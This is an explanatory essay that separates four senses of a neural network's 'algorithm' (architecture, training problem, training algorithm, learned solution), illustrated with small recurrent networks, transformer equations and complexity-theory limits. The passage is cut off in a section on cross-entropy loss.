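# What counts as the algorithm of a neural network: architecture, training algorithm, training problem and learned solution

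## Four things called the algorithm of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from other units, transforms the sum and passes on the result. Each connection between units has an adjustable number, called its weight, that determines how much one unit affects the other. Networks range in size from a handful of weights to many billions. Programmers give the weights starting values, usually at random, and then run a procedure called training, which changes them gradually until the network does well at some task, such as reading handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text.

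An algorithm is a definite method for getting from an input to an output. In ordinary software, that method is in the code a programmer wrote. A neural network has code too, but under a hundred lines can be enough to define one that learns to recognise objects in photographs. Those lines specify what arithmetic the network does, what counts as a mistake, and how training changes the weights in response. They don't specify how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog. That method, whatever it is, is in the millions of weights that training produced. "The algorithm" of a neural network can therefore mean any of four things.

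The *architecture* is the fixed sequence of operations a network applies to its input, with the values of the weights left unspecified. The *training problem* is the data or environment used for training, together with a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The *training algorithm* is the procedure that changes the weights to lower the loss, including its starting point and settings. The *learned solution* is the method by which the trained weights turn inputs into outputs. People choose the first three and write them down before training starts, so these are the designed levels. Researchers have to discover the learned solution afterwards, and have done so for some small networks, such as ones that do addition on a clock face.

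Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list nearly the same designed parts, but they divide the training problem into data and task. They point out that nothing about these parts is secret. Anyone who runs the training can record every weight and activation at every step (activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes one input). In their view, the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

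### A network with four weights

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a network small enough to write out in full. It has two neurons, and its state at any moment is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, the activity of each. The network is recurrent, meaning that the neurons feed back into each other and into themselves, so the state keeps changing as time passes:

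dx₁/dt = −x₁ + w₁₁·tanh(x₁) + w₁₂·tanh(x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + w₂₁·tanh(x₁) + w₂₂·tanh(x₂)

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a neuron's activity changes. On the right side, the first term pulls the activity back towards zero, and the other two are the inputs from the two neurons after they have gone through tanh, a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The four w's are the weights, and the two equations without values for the w's are the architecture.

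The network always starts in the state (1, 0), and its task is to be in the state (0, 1) at time 10. The loss is half the squared distance between where the state is at that moment and where it ought to be:

L = ½ · [ x₁(10)² + (x₂(10) − 1)² ]

The start, the target and this formula make up the training problem. The score does not depend on the route the state takes between time 0 and time 10, or on anything that happens afterwards.

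Turner and colleagues' training algorithm starts each weight at a random value between −1.5 and 1.5, then adjusts all four with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

The tanh makes these equations awkward to solve on paper, but a simplified version needs only school trigonometry. Drop the tanh, so that each neuron passes on its activity unchanged. Set w₁₁ and w₂₂ to 1, w₁₂ to −w and w₂₁ to w, where w is a single number still to be chosen. In matrix form this is W = [[1, −w], [w, 1]]. The connection from each neuron to itself now cancels the pull towards zero, and what remains is

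dx₁/dt = −w·x₂, dx₂/dt = w·x₁

These equations move the state around a circle of radius 1 at w radians per unit of time, so at time t it is at (cos wt, sin wt). The target is a quarter turn from the start (π/2, or about 1.571 radians), so a network with w = 0.157 (exactly, π/20) reaches it at time 10 with a loss of zero. A network with w = 0.785 (exactly, π/4) goes five times as fast, makes one and a quarter turns, and also reaches the target at time 10 with a loss of zero. At time 5, the slow network has turned through 45 degrees and the fast one through 225, which puts them on opposite sides of the circle. The two networks have the same architecture, training problem and loss, but they reach the target by different trajectories.

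The starting value of w determines which of the two solutions training reaches. For this family of networks the loss simplifies to L = 1 − sin(10w), which is zero at both 0.157 and 0.785 and rises to its maximum of 2 midway between them, at w = 0.471. Suppose training adjusts only w, and each step moves it downhill by one hundredth of the slope of the loss, which means adding 0.1·cos(10w) to w. Starting at 0.4, below the maximum, w moves to 0.335, 0.237, 0.165 and 0.157. Starting at 0.5, above the maximum, it moves to 0.528, 0.582, 0.672, 0.763 and 0.785.

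Turner and colleagues analyzed their own linear case, in which the state has two discrete steps to reach the target. Applying W twice must then send (1, 0) to (0, 1), so W must be a square root of a matrix that does this. A matrix can have several square roots, much as 9 has 3 and −3. They showed that a matrix that acts like a rotation has exactly two real square roots. For a plain quarter turn, these are turns of 45 and 225 degrees, which give the same two halfway points as before. Other matrices that send (1, 0) to (0, 1) have four roots. When they ran gradient descent from random starts, the results fell on these separate branches of roots.

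### Ten thousand training runs

With tanh back in place, Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 two-neuron networks on the same task from different random starts. They found qualitatively different solutions and picked three as representative. In one, the state moves to a fixed point near the target and stays there. In another, it enters a limit cycle, a closed loop that passes near the target and repeats for as long as the network runs. The third is a transient, in which activity grows, passes through the target at about the right time, and then decays to zero. The loss is computed only at time 10, so it doesn't distinguish these solutions, but their differences soon become visible if the networks keep running.

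Each trained network has four weights, so it is a point in a four-dimensional space. The plane through the three chosen examples accounts for 94 per cent of the variation among all the solutions, so a two-dimensional map of them is fairly accurate. On that map, some solutions lie along one continuous band and others on separate islands. The type of behaviour changes at one place along the band, so two networks with almost the same weights may still behave differently in the long run. Turner and colleagues do not report how many of the 10,000 networks ended up in each type, so their result shows that the solutions vary but not how common each type is. They also tried a different architecture, replacing tanh with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. No limit cycles appeared, and some networks now had states that grew without bound.

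Results from a two-neuron network may not carry over to harder tasks. Turner and colleagues noted that a complex task adds constraints, which could leave less freedom in how to solve it, but may also admit more methods. They trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three tasks from neuroscience experiments.

In *interval reproduction*, the network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, between 20 and 50 time steps apart, and must emit its own pulse the same interval after Set. One network did this with a single path through its state space that ends in the output pulse. Ready starts the state along the path, as if to count down the longest interval, and Set shifts it back to an earlier point. In another network, the state follows an almost circular curve until Set sends it to a different region. Both networks are accurate on the intervals used in training. On longer intervals, the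 first network emits its output before Set arrives, while the second turns out to have been following a limit cycle as it waited for Set.

In *delayed discrimination*, a network judges which of two pulses, separated by a variable gap, was stronger. Some networks hold the strength of the first pulse as a nearly stationary state that differs for each strength, and others hold it as a loop. In *interval discrimination*, a network judges which of two intervals was longer. Some networks use one path for both intervals, and others use two.

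To sort the networks, Turner and colleagues wrote a program that reduces each one to a small graph. Each node is a region of state space whose states share the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. Most networks fell into a few types. The four most common graphs covered 93 per cent of the networks for interval reproduction and 88 per cent for interval discrimination, while the eight most common covered 69 per cent for delayed discrimination. These percentages depend on a threshold that the user sets, and a stricter one would produce more types, but the threshold does not affect the contrasts in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

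They repeated interval reproduction with two other recurrent architectures, the GRU and the LSTM, which have extra gates to control what the network retains. Some types appeared under every architecture, but the most common type among the GRU networks had not appeared in any of the 400 plain networks.

Other work both supports and limits this finding. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to switch between rhythms. The same task and loss again led to different internal structures depending on the initialization, although one part of the structure stayed largely the same from run to run. In contrast, *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) describes a diverse set of networks that had to remember an angle and all developed a surface in state space along which the state drifts only slowly. Turner and colleagues also found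 one task, accumulating evidence under changing instructions, on which their networks differed only in degree.

Why some tasks allow several solutions and others do not is an open question. Turner and colleagues conjecture that one factor is how often the network must give an informative output. Their three tasks require an answer only at the end of a trial, while the tasks on which others had found uniform solutions seem to require one throughout. The circle example makes the conjecture plausible. If the loss also penalized any state other than 45 degrees at time 5, w = 0.785 would fail, though a still faster network with w = 1.414 would pass. If the loss penalized any departure from a steady quarter turn at every moment, only w = 0.157 would pass.

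### One word for several things

Technical writers do not reserve a separate word for each level, and specialists rarely need them to. Turner and colleagues use "algorithm" in at least three ways. In their abstract, they write of training machine learning algorithms, where the algorithm is what gets trained. Later they list the "learning algorithm" among the choices whose influence they did not explore, and by this they mean the training algorithm. In their conclusion, they write that the different solutions "represent distinct algorithms", using the word for the learned solution. Popular writers can combine these senses in a single phrase. The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, defines a neural network as "a brain-inspired algorithm that learns by itself from data", which describes an architecture and a training algorithm as if they were one object.

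"Neural network" is ambiguous in the same way. Simon and colleagues use it for the architecture, a function with its weights unspecified, when they list the parts of a deep learning system. When they say in their introduction that properly trained networks reach superhuman performance, the term also covers the learned solution. "Model" may be even more ambiguous. Statisticians call an equation with unknown coefficients a model, which corresponds to the architecture, while a company that releases a model releases trained weights. When Simon and colleagues describe learning as the movement of a model through the space of possible weights, they use "model" for something that stays the same while its weights change.

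Two people can seem to contradict each other only because they use "algorithm" for different things. If one says that the algorithm is simple and fits on a page, meaning gradient descent, and another says that nobody knows the algorithm, meaning the learned solution, both may be right. Part of the dispute over whether anyone understands these systems is a disagreement of this kind. In that dispute, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject all talk of mystery in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*.

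### Aristotle, Marr and the recipe for a network

Aristotle held that a full explanation of a thing names four causes: its material, its form, the process that produced it and its purpose. Turner and colleagues use this scheme to ask what counts as a solution. The architecture is the material, the underlying algorithm or dynamics is the form, the optimisation process is the producing cause, and the task is the purpose. These match the four levels one for one, probably more neatly than any other scheme in the literature. The match is weaker in their choice of measurements, where they represent a network's purpose by its responses to inputs that its training never covered. Those responses come from the trained weights, and networks with the same task gave different ones, so the responses are distinct from the task.

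Most researchers who want to separate levels instead use the three that the neuroscientist David Marr described in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level is what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level is how it represents the information and what steps it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, performs addition. It might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed, or use binary or even Roman numerals, and its parts can be cogs or silicon (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). Marr and Poggio had set out an earlier version with four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), where they called the levels nearly independent of one another.

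The programmer who writes as kripken (2026) uses a conventional chess program to explain why Marr's scheme matters for neural networks. The program's goal is to win, and it runs as compiled code on a chip, but knowing only those two facts doesn't help an opponent much. An opponent who learns that the program looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four. For neural networks, kripken argues, people know the goal and the mathematics of the units but not the level in between.

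The scheme leaves out learning, which Tomaso Poggio, Marr's co-author in 1976, called a "surprising omission". In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) proposed a longer list, from the top down: evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware. He argued that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing which algorithm the machine ends up with. In the same note he called deep learning networks probably "just a distraction". That forecast now looks wrong, and these networks are the clearest case of an ability reproduced without knowing the learned algorithm.

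Poggio printed two good objections from colleagues at the end of the note. Keith Nishihara said that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it belongs in a second column beside Marr's levels rather than in an extra row above them. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone could completely describe a system at the "learning" level, as one supposedly can at each of Marr's. Gradient descent supports Nishihara's point. Its goal is to lower the loss, Adam is one algorithm for doing so, and particular chips run it. The training algorithm can thus be described at all three of Marr's levels, but it is not part of a description of the trained network at any of them.

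The other levels match Marr's only in part. The learned solution is close to his algorithmic level. The training problem resembles his computational level, but that level concerns what the finished system computes, and the designers' score may leave much of that unspecified. The three two-neuron networks that settle, circle and fade had the same training problem, yet by time 20 they compute different things. The architecture has no clear place among Marr's levels. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, observes that one could argue for putting recurrent networks at any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the question. Relative to the learned solution, the two equations with blank weights are the machinery that runs a method, but relative to the chip they are an algorithm. Pillow takes this as a reason to drop the framework, but a milder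 conclusion seems enough. Marr's levels describe one finished system at three degrees of abstraction, whereas the four levels separate a product from what went into making it, so a person can have a use for both.

Neuroscientists who build artificial networks as models of the brain have moved towards the second kind of list. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards and colleagues proposed that their field try to explain brains through the three things a network's designer specifies, namely an architecture, a learning rule and an objective. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), Doerig, Sommers and colleagues explain that the architecture fixes which solutions are possible, and the objective and learning rule then determine the weights, of which ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network, has over 23 million. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a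 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, lists four such choices because it counts the training data separately from the objective.

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, teach the same three ingredients, which they call the learning problem, network architecture and training algorithm. They warn that the link from these ingredients to the network's final solution is "typically not rigorous". In some simplified cases, such as the single number w on the circle, a mathematician can solve the training process and derive the outcome. In other cases, Yang and Wang say, successfully training a network does not amount to knowing how it works, and a scientist's analysis begins with the trained network. They also recommend changing the ingredients within reason, training again, and seeing whether the conclusion still holds, which is easy for artificial networks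 and nearly impossible for brains. The 10,000 runs of Turner and colleagues support this advice, because a researcher who had trained only one network and found a fixed point might have reported that this is how such networks solve the task.

### Which of the four would have to change

We can place a claim about a neural network by testing which of the four would have to change for the claim to become false. It helps to imagine changing one level while keeping the others fixed. For the learned solution, this means replacing the trained weights with other weights, for example changing a weight from 0.157 to 0.785. For a two-neuron network that settles at a fixed point, the test gives these answers.

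| Claim | A change that would make it false | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The network has four adjustable numbers. | Add a third neuron. | Architecture |
| Its score does not depend on where the state is at time 5. | Add a second target at time 5. | Training problem |
| Its weights started out between −1.5 and 1.5. | Draw them from a wider range. | Training algorithm |
| At time 20 its state is still near the target. | Put in the weights of a network that cycles or fades. | Learned solution |

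The evidence needed for a claim also depends on its level. A reader can settle the first three claims in the table from the code. Settling the last one requires running the trained network past time 10 or analysing its weights.

Some claims depend on several levels at once. "Training on this task sometimes produces limit cycles" describes a collection of runs, and it stopped being true when Turner and colleagues changed the architecture by replacing tanh with ReLU. A different range of starting weights might also make it false. Any claim about what training tends to produce applies to a particular combination of architecture, training problem and training algorithm, and may not hold for another.

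Applying the test shows that other claims have several meanings. One example is the remark that a language model "only predicts the next word". A language model is a network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). If the remark is about the form of the output, only a different architecture would make it false. If it means that training rewarded only good predictions, a different training problem would make it false. But people often mean that the model contains no grammar, plan or representation of the situation, just a record of which words tend to follow which. This stronger claim is about the learned solution, because other weights in the same architecture could make it false while scoring equally well. Explaining how the model was scored in training supports only the claim about the training problem.

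## What can be concluded from the architecture

People also often say that language models are "just matrix multiplication" or "just a lot of logistic regressions". Both are claims about the architecture. Knowing what the network computes helps in judging whether these claims are accurate and what follows from them.

### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which have layers that move information between tokens and layers that process each token separately. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) give the equations for this computation. For example, if the text so far is "The cat sat", the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

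The first step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It looks up the token's vector in a table with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text. Krishnamurthy puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and the length of the vectors in Meta's Llama 3 at 4,096. Even with 50,000 tokens, a table of vectors that long holds about 205 million numbers, all of them weights.

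The next step is attention, which moves information between tokens. Take the newest token, "sat", and call its vector x. The layer multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get a vector q, the query. It multiplies the vector of every token so far, including "sat" itself, by two more matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for each token j. Then it computes

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

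a = W_O · (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ)

The first line gives each token a score, which is high when its key points in a similar direction to the query (d is the number of entries in each key). The second line applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The third line adds up the values, weighted by those shares, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. If the scores for "The", "cat" and "sat" were 0, 2 and 1, the shares would be 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so most of the information arriving at "sat" would come from "cat". Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, do this in parallel, and the layer adds their results to x.

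A feed-forward step then works on each token separately. If y is the vector after attention, the new vector is

y + W₂ · relu(W₁ · y + b₁) + b₂

where relu turns negative numbers into zero, as it did in some of the two-neuron networks. The network repeats attention and feed-forward once per layer, with different weights each time. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way.) Finally, it multiplies the last vector for "sat" by a matrix W_out, adds b_out and applies softmax, which gives one probability for each token in the vocabulary. The program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

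| Step | Fixed before training | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Token to vector | Vocabulary, length of the vectors | The vector for each token |
| Attention | The three formulas, the number of heads, the rule that no token draws on later ones | W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for every head |
| Feed-forward | relu, the number of units | W₁, b₁, W₂, b₂ |
| Output | softmax | W_out, b_out |

Apart from the vocabulary, nothing in the middle column is specific to language.

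### Matrix multiplication and logistic regression

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. If all of it were, there would be no point in having layers, because any stack of matrices reduces to a single matrix. In the same way, doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, gives this as the reason deep networks need a nonlinear function such as relu between the multiplications. Softmax and the product of queries with keys also make transformers nonlinear. Because of that product, the proportions in which an attention head mixes tokens are activations computed for each text, rather than values stored in the network.

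Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It takes a weighted sum of some input variables and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)))

*Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Amsterdam, describes a neural network as "a collection of interconnected logistic regression units". This is accurate for many older networks but fits a transformer less well, because relu replaces the squeezing function and attention has no counterpart in logistic regression. A transformer's output step is still a logistic regression, with one possible outcome for each token. In ordinary logistic regression, a person chooses the input variables, such as age and blood pressure. The inputs to a transformer's output step are thousands of numbers that the earlier layers computed, and we can't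 learn from the comparison what those numbers stand for.

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argue from the fact that each unit of a network does much the same mathematics as logistic regression, which experts understand. In a passage that kripken quotes, they ask "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?" and suggest that understanding one unit already implies a mechanistic understanding of more than one. kripken replies that a group of units can compute things that no single unit can.

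The standard small example is exclusive or, a function of two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its output should be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single unit answers 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero, which is also when a logistic unit gives a probability above one half. The four possible inputs then require

c ≤ 0, w₁ + c > 0, w₂ + c > 0, w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so no single unit computes exclusive or. Two relu units and an output unit are enough:

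h₁ = relu(a + b), h₂ = relu(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2·h₂

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without relu, the output would simplify to 2 − a − b, which is wrong when both inputs are 0. With relu, changing the output weight of −2 to −1 makes the network compute "a or b", and using h₂ alone as the output gives "a and b". Someone who fully understood each hidden unit but did not know the output weights could not tell which of the three functions the network computes.

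The example is also relevant to the preprint's statement, which kripken quotes, that networks "can only but provide correlations". If the four inputs are equally common, neither a nor b is correlated with their exclusive or, so the network has to combine them to get any information about the answer.

The table explains this network completely, so groups of units can be understood. But the explanation used the weights as well as the formula for a unit, and it was easy because there were only three units. In *From logistic regression to AI*, Cook accepts that a network is in some sense a very large logistic regression, and adds that "more is different". The argument by Guest and colleagues would need the step from one unit to many to be as easy for millions of units as for three, and nothing about a single unit guarantees that.

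### What some setting of the weights can do

The exclusive-or network is a small case of a general result. Its output depends only on the sum s = a + b. The expression relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 at s = 2. Adding a third unit, relu(s − 2), keeps it at 0 for larger s, which makes a triangular bump. A sum of enough bumps of different heights and widths can approximate any continuous curve to any accuracy. The universal approximation theorem extends this to any number of inputs. A network with one layer of nonlinear units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any accuracy, provided it has enough units.

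"Enough" can mean an absurdly large number. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) points out that a shallow network can always solve a task by memorising the answer to every possible input, if it is wide enough. For sequences of 100 zeros and ones, it would have to memorise about 10³⁰ answers. The theorem covers such lookup tables as well as elegant methods. It refutes the claim that networks cannot in principle represent a rule, but it isn't evidence that a particular network has learned one.

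A stronger property is Turing completeness. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. In 2021, Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing complete, but their proof needs numbers of unlimited precision. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes them as saying that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete. A newer proof in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey needs much less precision, but the transformer has to run repeatedly on text it has written itself, for as long as necessary. kripken explains that a transformer cannot loop within a single run. It can only execute an "unrolled" version of an algorithm, which has a fixed number of steps and works for problems up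 to a certain size.

### What no setting of the weights can do in one pass

Limits are harder to prove than abilities, because a limit has to hold for every possible setting of the weights. The usual method is to show that a simpler kind of machine can imitate a transformer with any weights, and then to work out what that machine cannot do.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything a transformer can compute in one pass is in the class TC⁰, if the number of layers is fixed and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The depth of these circuits, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay constant as the input gets longer, and the number of gates must grow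 no faster than some power of the input's length.

The basic argument is to replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Attention needs threshold gates because it averages over the whole text. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the number of layers stays the same. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which studies when a transformer can succeed without writing out its reasoning, starts from the same result.

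What TC⁰ excludes is mostly conjecture, because nobody has proved that it is smaller than NC¹, L, P or NP. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and each of the other classes contains the one before it. NC¹ allows the depth of a circuit to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. L contains the problems a program can solve with very little memory, P those it can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length, and NP those whose solutions it can check in that many steps.

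| Task, for inputs of any length | A single pass cannot do it if | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track the order of five objects through a series of swaps | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | No proof reported |
| Tell whether a path joins two points in a graph | TC⁰ ≠ L | No proof reported |
| Tell whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" | TC⁰ ≠ P | No proof reported |
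| Tell whether some assignment makes a logical formula true | TC⁰ ≠ NP | No proof reported; would follow from P ≠ NP |
| Decide whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal | No conjecture needed | Proved |

For this reason, *Let Me Think!* (2025) presents the TC⁰ result only as evidence that a transformer cannot decide whether two points are connected without intermediate steps. Another limit has been proved for transformers whose precision does not grow with input length. One pass through such a transformer can do only what constant-depth circuits without threshold gates can do, and mathematicians have known since the 1980s that these circuits cannot even take a majority vote over inputs of arbitrary length.

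Several old conjectures in complexity theory were disproved or proved in late 2026, so the table needs checking against recent news. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem shows that computing the permanent, which is like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs, requires very large circuits of additions and multiplications. The permanent is also on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of things a transformer cannot compute in one pass, but the new theorem does not confirm that limit. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than circuits of logic gates, and that the theorem does not carry over to logic circuits.

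The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how slow certain NP problems must be. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that this had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the VP ≠ VNP result had raised it to 96. Fortnow (2026), in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, wrote that P versus NP was still open on 3 December. Neither post mentions a separation of TC⁰ from the larger classes. A proof of P ≠ NP would settle the fourth row of the table but none of the three above it.

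Even the proved limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may easily solve small instances of all these problems. The theorems therefore don't establish whether a particular model will fail on a particular question of ordinary length.

### Writing out the steps

These limits apply to a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for every token, and each pass takes in the tokens written so far. The text a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore hold intermediate results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps for different numbers of steps.

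If n is the length of the input, a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n adds almost nothing to what the transformer can compute, and later work showed that it stays within TC⁰. With a number of steps proportional to n, the transformer can compute anything an ordinary program can compute in time proportional to n. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P. The last two results assume simplified attention that averages over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.

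In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, using the text it writes in place of the tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol the machine is reading, a forward pass adds up the moves so far to get the current position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then.

More layers help too. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can tell whether a path connects two points in a graph. So few layers could be enough because the network can double the length of the paths it covers at every stage. Once it has found which points are joined by paths of up to 8 links, it can join two such paths end to end to find every connection of up to 16. Widening a network of fixed depth is a poor substitute, since the width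 would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input's length.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* gathers some measurements from 2021 that agree with the theory. A model with six billion weights scored 20.6 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2 per cent when its developers trained it to give only the answer. Codex, an early model for writing programs, became two to three times less likely to succeed with each extra operation in a chain. These results don't confirm the theory, because the problems were short and the theorems are about long inputs. The models might also have failed for lack of suitable training.

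### A thousand steps in ten rounds

Liu and colleagues showed that a process with 1,000 steps often doesn't need 1,000 layers or 1,000 written tokens. They studied automata, which are systems with a limited number of states where the current state and each new input determine the next state. A row of five cups is an example, if the state is the order of the cups and each input swaps two of them.

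Finding the final order after 1,024 swaps doesn't require following the cups from one swap to the next, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. If the first exchanges places 1 and 2 and the next exchanges places 2 and 3, the cup from place 1 ends up in place 3, the one from place 2 in place 1, and the one from place 3 in place 2. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs turns 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements. Combining those in pairs gives 256, and after 10 rounds only one is left. The pairs in a round can all be combined at the same time, so each round needs only a fixed number of layers. Liu and colleagues proved that, for every finite automaton, a transformer can compute the state after each step in this way, with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

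For many automata, an even shallower network is enough. One layer can compute the final state of a light switch that someone flips many times. Attention averages the inputs, which gives the number of flips, and the feed-forward step determines whether that number is odd. Constant depth is possible for every automaton that decomposes into counters and simple memories. The five cups do not decompose in this way, so they are in the first row of the table.

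To see whether training finds such shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for them to have memorised all the possibilities. They also had far fewer layers than there were inputs in a sequence, so they cannot have processed the inputs one by one. Automata with a more complicated structure needed deeper networks, as the theory had suggested. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks found the methods used in the proofs. But on one task, moving along a line with a wall at each end, some attention heads picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as in the proof.

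On the light-switch task, the shortcuts became less accurate when the test sequences were longer than the training sequences or had a different proportion of flips. This is probably because the networks count the flips and then determine whether the total is odd. A random sequence of 100 inputs usually contains between 40 and 60 flips, so the training data include almost no examples with a total such as 85. Accuracy did not fall for recurrent networks, which update a state at each step, or for transformers that Liu and colleagues had trained to write out each state and to attend mainly to recent tokens.

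### From "can represent" to "will learn"

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will reach them. In another experiment on the five-object task, Liu and colleagues hid a random part of the correct states during training. This does not change what the architecture can represent, so the weights that solved the task before would still solve it. Yet when few states were visible, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while recurrent networks stayed accurate. Even with all the states visible, training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell during it.

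A network's failure to learn a task also doesn't show that its architecture is incapable of it, since there may be suitable weights that training did not find. As kripken notes, it is an open question whether training can reach every algorithm that a large enough network could represent.

Some conclusions about a particular model follow from its architecture alone. When a language model processes "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" cannot contain information from "river", because attention draws only on earlier tokens. If the model determines which kind of bank is meant, it does so at a later position. The model also cannot use more layers for a hard question than for an easy one within a single pass.

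The architecture also makes some methods more likely than others. A transformer processes all the tokens in a layer at once, which favours methods that combine many partial results in parallel, and the networks that learned shortcuts fit this expectation. But Liu and colleagues also got transformers to learn the step-by-step method by changing the training.

We cannot tell from the architecture whether a model solves a task by counting, by combining steps in pairs or by relying on memorised cases. A transformer with random weights performs the same kinds of operation in the same order as a trained one, but it produces gibberish. "It is just matrix multiplication" describes both equally well, so it cannot explain why only the trained one writes sensible text.

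## What can be concluded from the training problem

Training turns a transformer with random weights into one that writes sensible text. People often sum up this training by saying that a language model "just predicts the next token". They agree that language models start out by learning to predict text and that they output a probability for each token, but disagree about the method that the trained weights carry out. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the sceptical view as the belief that a model does little more than interpolate between the texts it has seen.

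### Cross-entropy

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which mostly uses text from the internet. As McCoy, Yao and colleagues explain in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that, at each position in a passage, the token that came next would get a higher probability if the model saw the passage again. Predicting the next token well involves many other tasks. A model that can summarise will be better at predicting what follows "In summary", and one that can add will be better at predicting what follows "17 + 34 =".

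The loss for this task is cross-entropy. At each position it is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. If the same context occurs many times with different continuations, the average loss there is

L = −(p₁·ln q₁ + p₂·ln q₂ + …)

where the p's are the true proportions of the continuations and the q's are the model's probabilities for them.

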